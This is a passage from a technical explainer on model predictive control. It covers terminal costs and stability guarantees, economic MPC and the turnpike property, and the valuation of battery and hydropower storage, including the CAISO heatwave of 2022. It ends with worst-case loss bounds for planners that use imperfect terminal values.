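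A heavily weighted $F$ reduces performance because it approximates the optimal cost less accurately. Limon and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the weight again as the system approaches the set point.

*Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (2021) measures how far $F$ falls short of the condition and proves that if the shortfall is below a certain threshold, the controller is stable at any horizon of one step or more. If the shortfall is very large, the guarantee requires about as long a horizon as it would with no terminal cost. $F$ can therefore be an approximation, such as a neural network. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) trained a network, whose inputs included the goal and an obstacle, to approximate the infinite-horizon cost for an industrial robot arm. They used it as the terminal cost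 to stabilise the controller while the arm avoided the obstacle.

### Guarantees without a terminal cost

Many controllers in practice have no terminal cost. Chen mentions examples in air traffic control, smart grids and autonomous driving, where the rest of the task is too complicated to capture in a suitable function. Such a controller relies on a long enough horizon for stability, and engineers would like to know in advance how long the horizon must be.

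The main approach relaxes the decrease condition. Let $V_H(x)$ be the cost of the best $H$-step plan with zero terminal cost. Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes*, requires only that

$$V_H(x) - V_H(x^+) \ge \alpha\,\ell(x,u)$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Any positive $\alpha$ is enough for stability, given mild conditions on the stage cost. Adding up over all steps, as before, shows that the total cost is at most $V_H(x)/\alpha$. Since $V_H$ leaves out everything after step $H$, it can't exceed the optimal cost, so the controller costs at most $1/\alpha$ times the optimum. The number $\alpha$ is the *suboptimality index*. For the doubling system with four steps it is 0.48, which guarantees a cost of at most 2.08 times the optimum. The actual figure is 1.60.

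To find $\alpha$ this way, one has to know $V_H$. A cruder method needs a single number $C$ such that, from any state and for any horizon, the best plan costs at most $C$ times the lowest possible stage cost in that state. Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, use the resulting guarantee that the controller is stable if

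$$H > 2 + \frac{\ln(C-1)}{\ln C - \ln(C-1)}.$$

*Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (Grüne, Pannek and colleagues, 2010) shows that this bound grows like $C\ln C$. Schurig and colleagues apply it to a network in which goods move through five storage points to a destination, with limits on storage and flow. They obtain $C$ from a simple routing rule that respects the limits, because the best plan can cost no more than the rule. This gives $C=6.4$ and a minimum horizon of 12 steps. With 16 steps, $\alpha$ is 0.54, and in a simulation the planner's total cost was 56.5, compared with 112 for the routing rule.

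For the doubling system, $C$ is 31.3 and the formula requires 108 steps, although four are enough. The formula has to cover every system with the same $C$, including the worst cases. Grüne proves that whenever the index computed from bounds of this kind is negative, there is a system that satisfies the bounds but that the planner fails to stabilise. In his construction, the optimal plan from each of two states begins by moving to the other, so the planner alternates between them forever.

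Knowing the costs in more detail shortens the guaranteed horizon. Grüne compares systems that all have $C = 6$. In one, the stage cost starts at up to three times its minimum and halves at every step, and the guaranteed horizon is 11 steps. In another, the stage cost starts at no more than 1.2 times its minimum and falls by a fifth at every step, and the guaranteed horizon is 4 steps. Keeping the initial cost low therefore shortens the guaranteed horizon more than making the cost fall quickly.

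A designer can use this to shorten the horizon by reducing the weight on control in the stage cost. In one of Grüne's examples, halving that weight cut the guaranteed horizon from 12 steps to 5. The doubling system needs three steps rather than four if the control term is $u^2$ instead of $10u^2$. But changing the weight also changes the problem being solved. If the 10 represented the price of fuel, the controller with the shorter horizon would be designed for a tenth of that price.

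Putting extra weight on the last planned stage cost can also help, but too much can have the opposite effect. For a system whose stage cost starts at up to 1.5 times the minimum and falls by a quarter each step, a weight of 3 reduced the shortest horizon for which Grüne's analysis guarantees stability from 7 to 6, but a weight of 25 raised it to 9.

A stable controller can also fail the test. Pannek and Worthmann give an example with two states in which a three-step planner is stable, although $V_H$ rises after the first step for some starting states. $V_H$ always fell when they compared it every second step instead. Their algorithms use this by checking the decrease while the controller runs and tolerating a temporary failure.

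*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, late 2026) combines a long horizon with a terminal cost. The planner computes $H$ ordinary steps and then a "tail" of $M$ more, whose stage costs it multiplies by a weight $w$, so the tail acts as a terminal cost of $w\,V_M$. If an $M$-step planner would be stable near the set point, with index $\alpha$, then $V_M$ falls there by at least $\alpha$ times the stage cost. Setting $w$ to at least $1/\alpha$ makes the weighted tail fall by at least the full stage cost, which restores the classical condition without anyone having to design a terminal cost or a local controller.

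In the doubling system, a four-step tail has $V_M = 24.1x^2$ and needs a weight of 2.08. The product is $50.1x^2$, well above the $31.3x^2$ that the classical condition requires. With one ordinary step in front of this tail, the total cost is 3 per cent above the optimum. A plain five-step planner's cost is only 2 per cent above it, so the weight brings no benefit in this unconstrained case.

A larger weight $w$ on $V_M$ is useful when there are constraints, because $V_M$ needs to behave well only in a small region around the set point. Limon and colleagues' argument implies that increasing the weight then extends the stability guarantee to more starting states, up to nearly all those from which the system can reach that region in $H$ steps. Perez and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state system, using ten ordinary steps and a tail of six, the shortest tail that stabilises it. The smallest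 permitted weight is 1.31, and they raise it as far as 10,000 to enlarge the set of starting states covered. Their general bound on the total cost is $w$ times the optimum, so it guarantees very little about performance when the weight is 10,000.

*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) describes a similar method where the terminal cost is the scaled cost of running a stabilising controller for a limited number of steps. This terminal cost adapts to a new set point without a redesign, but the designer must already know a stabilising controller.

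### How much the end condition costs

The simplest way to satisfy the classical condition is to make every plan end exactly at the set point. The terminal set is then a single point, and the local controller keeps the system there. Because all plans end in the same state, they have the same terminal cost, so it doesn't affect which plan is chosen.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients*, tested this against a larger terminal set and against a planner with neither a terminal set nor a terminal cost. They simulated an unstable system with two states, modelled loosely on an upright pendulum. The controllers predicted its behaviour from 200 recorded measurements with slight noise, and one planning step was 0.2 seconds. These are the total costs:

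| Horizon | Plans end at the set point | Plans end in a terminal set | No terminal set or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.2 | 15.7 | diverges |
| 10 | 20.2 | 14.6 | diverges |
| 15 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 33.8 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 16.9 |

At six steps, requiring the controller to reach the set point exactly made the total cost three times as high as with the terminal set. The controller had to get there within 1.2 seconds of predicted time, so it pushed its control to the limit of 4, whereas control peaked at 1.2 with the terminal set. Even a set at one hundredth of the full level helped, giving a cost of 34.5. By 20 steps the difference had almost vanished, because a plan of that length can reach the set point more gradually.

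The last column comes from longer simulations, but this hardly affects the comparison. When Yang and colleagues ran the six-step planner with a terminal set for the same length of time, its cost was again 15.7. It also took less computing time, 129 seconds in total against 200 for the 20-step planner without terminal ingredients. Because the 20-step planner lacks both the terminal set and the terminal cost, the experiment doesn't show which of the two prevents the divergence. The experiment also covers only one small linear system.

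### Stable, but at what?

Optimal behaviour and stable behaviour can come apart when future costs are discounted. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the Bellman equation along the optimal path is $V^*(x) = \ell(x,u) + \gamma V^*(x^+)$. Rearranging it gives

$$V^*(x^+) - V^*(x) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,V^*(x) - \ell(x,u)}{\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the optimal cost falls from one step to the next only if $V^*(x)$ is less than $\ell(x,u)/(1-\gamma)$. *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control* (2020) points out that the usual decrease condition is therefore not enough with discounting, and adds a lower limit on $\gamma$.

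In the doubling system, the optimal policy is itself unstable if $\gamma$ is below about 0.476. At 0.4, the deviation grows by 18 per cent a step, because the control cost of correcting it now exceeds the discounted future cost that the correction would avoid. A planner with the exact $V^*$ as its terminal cost would do the same. The discount factors of 0.95 and above that are common in reinforcement learning are well above this threshold, but a system that grows more slowly or has a higher control cost could need a higher discount factor.

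A stable controller can also perform poorly. With a terminal weight of 11, the doubling system is stable, but its cost is four times the optimum. The classical stability proof also assumes that the stage cost is lowest at the set point, so it doesn't apply directly to a plant whose operator wants to maximise profit rather than hold a fixed state.

Most importantly, the proof takes the stage cost as given. Suppose $x$ is the deviation of a tank from 80 degrees, but the product needs 60. Every inequality still holds, and the controller reliably brings the tank to 80 degrees and keeps it there. The weight on control raises a milder version of the same problem. With $10u^2$ in the stage cost, the optimal controller leaves 48 per cent of a deviation after each step, and with $u^2$ it leaves 38 per cent. Both controllers are stable, and deciding which is right requires knowing how much control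 effort matters.

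## Why do planners with an economic objective run down their stocks at the end of the horizon?

Suppose a battery holds 1 MWh at 08:00 and cannot recharge before night. Its planner uses six hourly prices, from 08:00 to 13:00, and the highest is 25 dollars per MWh at 09:00. The price at 19:00 is 80 dollars, but that hour is beyond the horizon. With a terminal value of zero, energy left in the battery at the end of the plan has no value, so the planner sells at 25 dollars. The battery is already empty when the 19:00 price enters the horizon at 14:00.

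Giving each MWh left at the end of the plan a value of $v$ dollars sets a selling threshold. The planner sells if the best price in view is above $v$ and otherwise waits. At $v=20$ it still sells for 25. At $v=50$ it doesn't sell in the morning, but once the evening price comes into view at 14:00, the planner waits for the evening and sells for 80. At $v=100$ it doesn't sell at all, and if every day has the same prices it never will.

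Any $v$ between 25 and 80 gives the best sale. Adding the same constant to the value of every end state doesn't change the decision, which depends on the slope of the terminal value, or how much one more unit of stock adds to it.

### Water values and battery bids

Operators of hydropower reservoirs have the same problem with water. *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) describes a planning model with no terminal value for water. Without a constraint on final water levels, the model would empty every reservoir by the end of the horizon to save on fuel, so it includes a requirement that each reservoir finish at its starting level.

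The alternative is to put a price on the stored water. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) defines the *water value* of a reservoir as the net revenue that one more unit of stored water can earn in the future. According to *Large-scale hydropower models in StochasticPrograms.jl* (2021), a producer that estimates this value too high may save water and buy power to meet its commitments. If the estimate is too low, the producer generates too much and sells the excess.

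The value of a unit of water depends on the place and season. In *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019), water in an upper reservoir is worth more because it later passes through a lower reservoir's turbines too. *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning* (2024), a study of Portland General Electric's reservoirs, estimates that an extra unit can generate more electricity in July than in January. The value also falls as a reservoir fills. *Large-scale hydropower models* captures this by solving a simplified problem for the week ahead and approximating future revenue with planes whose slopes are the water values at different reservoir levels.

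*A state-of-charge based formulation for storage participation in electricity markets* (Baldick, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for batteries. Owners would submit one bid for the energy left at the end of the day instead of bidding for each hour, and the grid operator would work out when to charge and discharge. In the paper's example, a battery stores 90 per cent of the energy it buys, and wear costs 1 dollar for each MWh bought or sold. If the owner values stored energy at 40 dollars per MWh, holding it to the end of the day is better than selling at any price below 41 dollars. Buying energy to hold is worthwhile only below 35 dollars, because each MWh bought becomes 0.9 MWh stored, which is worth 36 dollars, minus 1 dollar for wear.

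Baldick then changes the battery's bid in an example with plenty of solar power at midday and a thermal plant that offers electricity at 50 dollars. The battery is full, at 800 MWh, with eight hours of the day left. With a bid of 40 dollars, it discharges completely by midnight. With a bid of 55, the thermal plant runs at full power for those eight hours, the battery supplies only the 300 MWh that the plant can't, and 500 MWh remain. Whether saving that energy was worth the extra fuel depends on the next day's prices. Nobody pays the owner for stored energy itself, so the owner bears most of the risk of a bad forecast.

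### California's batteries on 6 September 2022

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid. On 6 September 2022, during a heatwave, demand reached a record 52,061 MW. Batteries were supposed to help in the evening, when solar output falls and demand is still high, but many discharged in the afternoon.

CAISO's real-time program looked only 50 minutes ahead. Bautista Alderete (2023) explains in *Performance of Batteries in CAISO During the 2022 Heat Wave* that early discharge looked profitable over those 50 minutes, and that the horizon was "too short to foresee" the need to hold energy back. Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2024) report in *Opinion on Order 831 Rules for Bidding above the Soft Offer Cap* that battery output began to climb at 13:30 and was at least 1,500 MW between 15:00 and 16:00. The batteries then entered the evening with too little charge.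 CAISO could not meet its reserve requirement with the resources it had and prepared to disconnect up to 800 MW of customers' demand, but it avoided rolling blackouts.

With such a short horizon, the price at which an owner offers to discharge has to take the place of $v$. A new offer took at least 75 minutes to come into force, and Bushnell and colleagues consider this delay the main problem that afternoon. The program's horizon didn't reach the evening, and the owners couldn't raise their prices in time. A cap of 1,000 dollars on offers mattered less, since it affected perhaps a few hundred megawatts. CAISO (2022) also reported a software fault that prevented some batteries from charging optimally. It is also unclear whether other power plants could have replaced the batteries in the afternoon, so we don't know how much a better price on stored energy would have helped. The CAISO Department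 of Market Monitoring (2021) had already seen batteries discharge at a loss in real time, and had suggested a longer look-ahead.

Requiring batteries to keep a set amount of energy also prevents early discharge, but the requirement applies even when the grid badly needs that energy. On 16 August 2023, minimum-charge requirements kept about 20 batteries from discharging while prices rose as high as the $1,000 cap. Bushnell and colleagues think the requirements may have caused the price spike.

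Battery capacity in CAISO's market grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 16,531 MW in June 2026. CAISO's *Straw Proposal on Default Energy Bids, Uplift, and State-of-Charge Management Topic Groups* (2026) presents a version of Baldick's single bid for discussion. It calls a fixed final charge a "primal" solution and a price on the final charge a "dual" one. Some market participants support the idea, while the utility PG&E and a traders' association warn that it could oversimplify how batteries work and invite strategic bidding.

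### The turnpike property

Control engineers call MPC *economic* when its stage cost measures something like money or energy use instead of distance from a set point. Alamir and Pannocchia (2020) point out in *A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint* that a plant can then do better for a while than in its best steady state. Running down a stock is a simple way to do this.

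Take a workshop with $x$ machines. Each machine earns 1 per period, half of them wear out every period, and buying $u$ new ones costs $u^2/2$:

$$x^+ = \tfrac12 x + u, \qquad \text{profit} = x - \tfrac12 u^2.$$

To keep the number of machines constant, the workshop must buy $u = x/2$. The best steady state has four machines, purchases of two per period and a profit of 2. (Fractions of a machine are allowed.) This is the best six-period plan from four machines if the terminal value is zero:

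| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Machines afterwards | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.67 | 3.34 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

The planner buys no machines in the last period because they would start earning only after the plan ends. In a 20-period plan that starts with no machines, the stock rises to almost four, stays there for most of the plan and declines in the last few periods.

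This pattern is the *turnpike property*. For a long enough horizon, the best plan moves close to the best steady state, stays there and leaves near the end, as a driver on a long trip joins a motorway and leaves it near the destination. The number of periods spent away from the steady state stays below a limit that does not grow with the horizon. *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC* (Faulwasser and Zanon, 2020) traces early observations of the pattern to John von Neumann in the 1930s and 1940s, and the name to a 1958 economics book by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow.

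A little algebra shows where the incentive to leave comes from. In the workshop,

$$\text{profit} - 2 = 2\,(x - x^+) - \tfrac12 (u-2)^2.$$

Profit can exceed 2 only if the stock falls, and each lost machine contributes 2. Adding up over $H$ periods gives

$$\text{total profit} = 2H + 2\,(x_0 - x_H) - \tfrac12 \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} (u_k - 2)^2.$$

A planner with no terminal value therefore gains 2 for every machine missing at the end. This gain cannot exceed $2x_0$, however long the plan, but every period in which purchases differ from two adds a cost, so staying far from the steady state for long is not worthwhile.

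*Strict dissipativity* states the same idea for general systems. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar u$ be the best steady state and its action, and $\ell$ the stage cost. The condition requires a non-negative function $S(x)$, the *storage function*, with

$$S(x^+) - S(x) \;\le\; \ell(x,u) - \ell(\bar x,\bar u) - \alpha\big(\|(x,u)-(\bar x,\bar u)\|\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with distance. $S$ works like a book value for the stock. Whenever the cost is lower than in the steady state, the book value must fall, and it can't fall for ever. In the workshop, $S = 2x$ gives the inequality with a margin that depends only on purchases, and adding $0.1(x-4)^2$ to $S$ makes the margin depend on the stock as well. Faulwasser and Zanon note that, under some technical conditions, strict dissipativity and the turnpike property are equivalent.

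### What replanning does to the last stretch

The workshop makes a new six-period plan after each period, so it never reaches the last period of any plan. The decline planned for the end still lowers the first purchase, which is 1.94 in the table instead of 2.

The shortfall comes from working backwards. A machine bought in the last period is worth nothing to the planner. One bought a period earlier is worth 1, the one before that $1 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$, then 1.75, and so on. The numbers approach the true worth of 2 but never reach it. Every new plan makes the same small error in its first purchase, and the stock settles too low:

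| Horizon | First purchase | Machines in the long run | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 3.88 | 1.998 |

Faulwasser and Zanon compare three ways of ending the plan. All three rely on strict dissipativity, but none requires the designer to know the storage function.

The first is to require every plan to end exactly at the best steady state. The controller then settles there from any starting state that allows such a plan. With a short horizon, the requirement can be expensive or impossible to meet. If the workshop had no machines and planned only one period ahead, it would have to buy four at once, at a cost of 8, although the best policy is to buy two.

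The second has no terminal condition. With a long enough horizon, the controller approaches the steady state but generally settles only near it, as the workshop does. Under some further continuity conditions, the remaining distance shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

The third adds a linear terminal cost, $\bar\lambda^{\top} x_H$, and lets the plan end anywhere. $\bar\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the steady-state problem, which is to minimise $\ell(x,u)$ subject to $x = f(x,u)$. This multiplier is a *shadow price*, which measures how much the best steady cost would change if a little extra stock arrived free in every period. A free machine per period would raise the workshop's profit by 2 per period, which is the same as lowering its cost by 2, so $\bar\lambda = -2$ and each machine left at the end lowers the plan's cost by 2.

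This credit exactly offsets the gain from running the stock down. Adding $2x_H$ to the total profit above leaves

$$2H + 2x_0 - \tfrac12 \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} (u_k-2)^2,$$

and the planner buys two machines in every period, whatever its horizon. The cancellation is the same as for potential-based bonuses.

The workshop is an especially easy case. In general, a linear terminal cost has the right slope only at the steady state, which is why Faulwasser and Zanon call it *gradient-correcting*. They prove that the controller settles exactly on the steady state if the horizon is long enough and some regularity conditions hold, but the theorem doesn't give the required length. Their stability result doesn't rely on the Lyapunov condition on the terminal cost, which a linear function would not normally satisfy.

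### A chemical reactor

Faulwasser and Zanon tried all three on a simulated reactor in which a substance A turns into a product B. The state consists of their concentrations, $x_A$ and $x_B$. The control $u$ is a flow between 0 and 20 that brings in fresh A and carries off some of the mixture:

$$x_A^+ = x_A + 0.01u(1-x_A) - 0.12x_A, \qquad x_B^+ = x_B - 0.01u\,x_B + 0.12x_A.$$

The stage cost is $-2u\,x_B + 0.5u + 0.1(u-12)^2$. The first term is the revenue from B, the second is the cost of the flow, and the third is a penalty for moving the flow away from 12. In the best steady state, both concentrations are 0.5, the flow is 12 and the profit is 6 per step.

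The multiplier is $(-100,-200)$, so a unit of A in the tank is worth 100 and a unit of B is worth 200. One can check this by following each substance. At a flow of 12, each step the outflow removes 12 per cent of B and earns 24 for each unit of concentration, so a unit of B eventually earns $24/0.12 = 200$. Half of any extra A turns into B and the outflow carries off the rest, so A is worth half as much.

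With a one-step horizon and no terminal cost, the controller's objective gives no value to product left in the tank after that step. At the best steady state, the controller would therefore raise the flow from 12 to 14.5. As this washes product out of the tank, revenue falls and the controller lowers the flow until it settles at about 14.1, with concentrations of 0.54 and 0.46. The profit is then 5.48 per step, 9 per cent below that at the best steady state.

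With the linear terminal cost, each unit of flow still earns $2x_B$ from selling product, but it also removes $0.01x_B$ of a substance worth 200 per unit, which cancels the gain. The one-step controller then follows the rule $u = 14.5 - 5x_A$, which gives a flow of 12 at the steady state.

| End of the plan | Horizon needed | Final distance from the best state | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
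| Exactly at the steady state | 7 | 0 | The best steady state |
| No terminal condition | 1, to settle nearby | Less than $0.076\,e^{-0.29H}$ | Neither the steady state nor the multiplier |
| Linear terminal cost | 1 | 0 | The multiplier |

The first controller needs a horizon of seven steps because, from some starting mixtures, the reactor can't reach the steady state any sooner. Without a terminal condition, the bound on the remaining distance is 0.057 for a one-step horizon and about 0.004 for ten steps. Faulwasser and Zanon found these horizons by simulating a sample of starting states. They compared where each controller settles, but had no proof that the one with the linear terminal cost also earns more on the way there, and they called for tests on harder examples.

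A designer with an accurate model can find both $\bar x$ and the multiplier $\bar\lambda$ by solving the steady-state problem. Faulwasser and Zanon add that the designer need not know the multiplier beforehand. The controller can infer it from its own predictions if the model is accurate, or estimate it from plant data if the model isn't.

Alamir and Pannocchia use neither quantity. Their objective penalizes every change in the state and puts a large weight on the last planned step, so that plans end close to some steady state with a low cost. If both weights are high enough and the best steady state can be reached within the horizon, the controller settles as close to that state as the designer wants. However, the penalty also discourages profitable movement along the way, and allowing such movement is one reason to use an economic objective.

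### When the best operation is a cycle

A battery earns money by charging and discharging, so it operates best in a daily cycle, and these steady-state results don't directly apply. Planning without a terminal condition can then fail at arbitrarily long horizons. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with three states, −1, 0 and 1. From −1 the planner can wait or move to 0, and either costs 1. Moving from 0 to 1 is free, and moving back costs 1.5. The best policy goes to 0 and then alternates between 0 and 1, at an average cost of 0.75.

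With a horizon of three, leaving at once costs $1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5$, while waiting one step first costs $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. The second plan has the lower total because it ends just before the move that costs 1.5. The planner waits, plans again and gets the same result, so it waits forever at a cost of 1 per step. The same happens at every longer odd horizon, while at even horizons the planner leaves immediately.

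A terminal cost that is 0.75 higher in state 1 than in state 0 removes the problem. Leaving now then costs 2.5 and waiting costs 2.75, so the planner leaves. Finding the value 0.75 requires knowing the best cycle. Schwenkel and colleagues instead give the steps of the plan linearly decreasing weights, in this case 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Leaving now then costs 1.5 and waiting costs 1.67, so the planner again leaves. They prove that with such weights the average cost approaches the best possible as the horizon grows, and the designer does not need to know the cycle or its length.

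When prices follow a cycle, the right terminal price also depends on where in the cycle the plan ends. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (2026) points out that stored energy has a higher opportunity cost in the hours before the daily price peak than during it. In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 50 is right all morning. But if some energy is left after the evening peak and the next day's prices will be no higher than 25, a planner that still uses 50 will not sell that energy for 40 at 21:00.

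## How large a loss can a small error in the terminal value cause?

In the earlier example with plans A and B, one wrong choice lost 2.75. A planner that repeats such mistakes at every step can lose far more, but the total loss is limited.

### The worst case

Suppose the model is exact, the planner always finds the plan with the highest score, and $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ at every state. No plan's score is then off by more than $\gamma^H\varepsilon$, so, as shown earlier, the chosen plan can be worse than the best one by at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$. If the planner takes action $a$ and moves to $s'$, then

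$$V^*(s) - \big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\,\big] \le 2\gamma^H\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the loss from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The planner doesn't act optimally afterwards, though, because it replans at $s'$ with the same $\hat V$. Let $L(s)$ be the total loss from $s$ onwards. Then

$$L(s) \le 2\gamma^H\varepsilon + \gamma L(s').$$

The same inequality holds at $s'$ and at every later state, so

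$$L(s) \le 2\gamma^H\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee published the one-step case in 1994. Treating the last $H-1$ steps as part of the terminal value, as in the opening section, gives a value within $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon$ of $V^*$, so the general case also follows from their result.

The table gives the largest possible loss as a multiple of $\varepsilon$:

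| Discount factor | $H=1$ | $H=3$ | $H=10$ | $H=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 194 | 181 | 73 |
| 0.995 | 398 | 394 | 380 | 242 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, planning three steps instead of one lowers the bound on the loss by only 2 per cent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total value can't exceed 100, so the three-step bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.52, roughly half a per cent of the largest possible value.

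The bound is too pessimistic when much of the error is the same in every state. Only differences between errors affect the choice, so we can replace $2\varepsilon$ with the gap between the highest and lowest error.

### Waiting for ever

An agent can collect a prize of 16 once, or wait a step and earn nothing. Collecting takes it to state A, and from there it moves to state B and stays for good. Neither A nor B offers any further reward, so both are truly worth 0. The terminal value function gives A a value of +1 and B a value of −1. It correctly gives the waiting state 16. With gamma at 0.9 and two steps of planning, these are the scores:

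| Plan | Discounted reward | Discounted terminal value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect now, then move to B | 16 | 0.81 × (−1) | 15.19 |
| Wait, then collect | 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 | 0.81 × 1 | 15.21 |
| Wait twice | 0 | 0.81 × 16 | 12.96 |

The agent waits, intending to collect at the next step. At the next step it is in the same state with the same terminal values, so it computes the same scores and waits again. It never collects, so it loses 16, just under the bound of 16.2.

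If the agent had carried out its two-step plan in full, it would have collected one step late and lost 1.6. Instead, it replans at every step and chooses to wait again. Each decision to wait loses 1.6 by the measure used above, which assumes the agent acts optimally from then on, so the discounted losses add up to $1.6\,(1+0.9+0.81+\dots) = 16$.

The loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. For a prize of $P$, the agent waits whenever $0.1P < 1.62$, so it loses just under 16.2 when the prize is just below 16.2. At longer horizons, longer chains of worthless states after the prize also bring the loss arbitrarily close to the bound.

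With the original values, a one-step planner collects at once, since collecting scores $16 + 0.9 = 16.9$ and waiting scores 14.4. A three-step planner also collects, because its best score is 15.27 if it collects now and 13.69 if it waits. Going from one step to two therefore lowers the bound from 18 to 16.2 but raises the actual loss from 0 to 16.

Only the three-step planner is safe against every error of this size. The best action in the waiting state beats the other by 1.6, and a planner can't choose wrongly there if $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ is smaller than that. For $\varepsilon = 1$, it is 1.8 at one step, 1.62 at two and 1.46 at three. The one-step planner collects because the errors happen to make collecting look better. The same reasoning explains a result that Bertsekas cites for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, which is that a planner with a long enough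 horizon is exactly optimal, however bad its terminal value. The horizon is long enough once $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ falls below the smallest positive action gap.

### Which published bounds fit a planner that replans?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a much smaller bound on the loss, $\gamma^H\varepsilon$, and cites a book by Bertsekas for it. In the waiting example this bound is 0.81, but the agent loses 16. The formula leaves out the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$. It does correctly bound the difference between the score of the planner's best plan and $V^*$. In the example that score is 15.21 and the true value is 16, so the estimate is off by only 0.79 even though the agent earns nothing.

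Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a bound for planners that use both a learned model and a learned terminal value. When the model is exact and the planner optimises perfectly, their bound is

$$\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

The denominator is $1-\gamma^H$ because the proof assumes that the agent carries out all $H$ planned steps before it plans again. The losses from successive plans then add up as $1+\gamma^H+\gamma^{2H}+\dots$. Sikchi and colleagues say in their appendix that they made this assumption for simplicity, but their system, LOOP, replans after every step.

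In the waiting example their formula gives 8.53. That covers an agent that carries out its whole plan and loses 1.6, but not one that replans and loses 16. (Their theorem also requires rewards and terminal values that are never negative. Adding 0.1 to every reward, and 1 to every true and estimated value, satisfies this without changing any decision or loss.)

The difference between the denominators matters most when gamma is close to 1, because the correct bound is then almost $H$ times as large. At three steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives 65 times $\varepsilon$, but a planner that replans could lose 194 times $\varepsilon$. Under the formula, the bound for three steps is about a third of the bound for one, while the correct bound barely improves. This doesn't make it wise to carry out whole plans in practice, because the example leaves out disturbances and model errors,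 which are the usual reasons for replanning.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measure the error slightly differently, against the optimal value of each state-action pair. Their bound has the same denominator, $1-\gamma^H$, although they describe a controller that executes one action and then replans. With an exact model, the bound is again 8.53, and the loss in the waiting example exceeds it.

Theorem 3.1 in *TD-M(PC)²* concerns a planner that trains a policy network alongside its terminal value, as TD-MPC2 does. Lin and colleagues compare the terminal value with the value of that learned policy, $V^\pi$, instead of with $V^*$. This has a practical advantage, because one can run the policy and add up its rewards, whereas $V^*$ is usually unknown. The disadvantage is that $V^\pi$ may itself be far from $V^*$. A standard result for this kind of training limits that distance, in the long run, to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.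 Adding the error $\varepsilon$ itself gives $(1+\gamma^2)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, and their bound becomes

$$\frac{2\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma^H)(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

In the waiting example, suppose training keeps returning the same wrong values. The learned policy, which looks one step ahead, collects at once, so $V^\pi = V^*$ and $\varepsilon$ is still 1. The bound is then about 1,543, which is far too loose for the example to violate.

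The proof still has a gap. Lin and colleagues say that their planner executes only the first action, but they take the denominator $1-\gamma^H$ from Sikchi and colleagues. That step assumes that the actions the agent takes score at least as well as any other plan. This fails in the example, where the agent waits twice, which scores 12.96, although collecting at once scores 15.19. With $1-\gamma$ as the denominator, the bound would be about 2,932.

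| Bound, with an exact model | Error measured against | Steps executed per plan | Does the denominator fit? | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Yee, extended to $H$ steps | $V^*$ | One | Yes | 16.2 |
| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* | $V^*$ | One | No, it is missing | 0.81 |
| Sikchi and colleagues | $V^*$ | All $H$ in the proof, one in LOOP | Only for the proof | 8.53 |
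| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Optimal value of state and action | One | No | 8.53 |
| Lin and colleagues | Value of the learned policy | One | No | 1,543 |

### When the model is wrong too

If the terminal value were the only source of error, a longer horizon would always lower the bound. But a longer plan also relies on more predictions. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes an object using a model in which the object never rolls or slides away. The robot keeps over-correcting and may eventually push the object off the surface.

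Sikchi and colleagues describe the model's error with a single number, here called $\delta$. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world give to any set of next states. After $t$ steps, the predicted and real probabilities can differ by up to $t\delta$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and terminal values between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the model error can change the score of an $H$-step plan by at most

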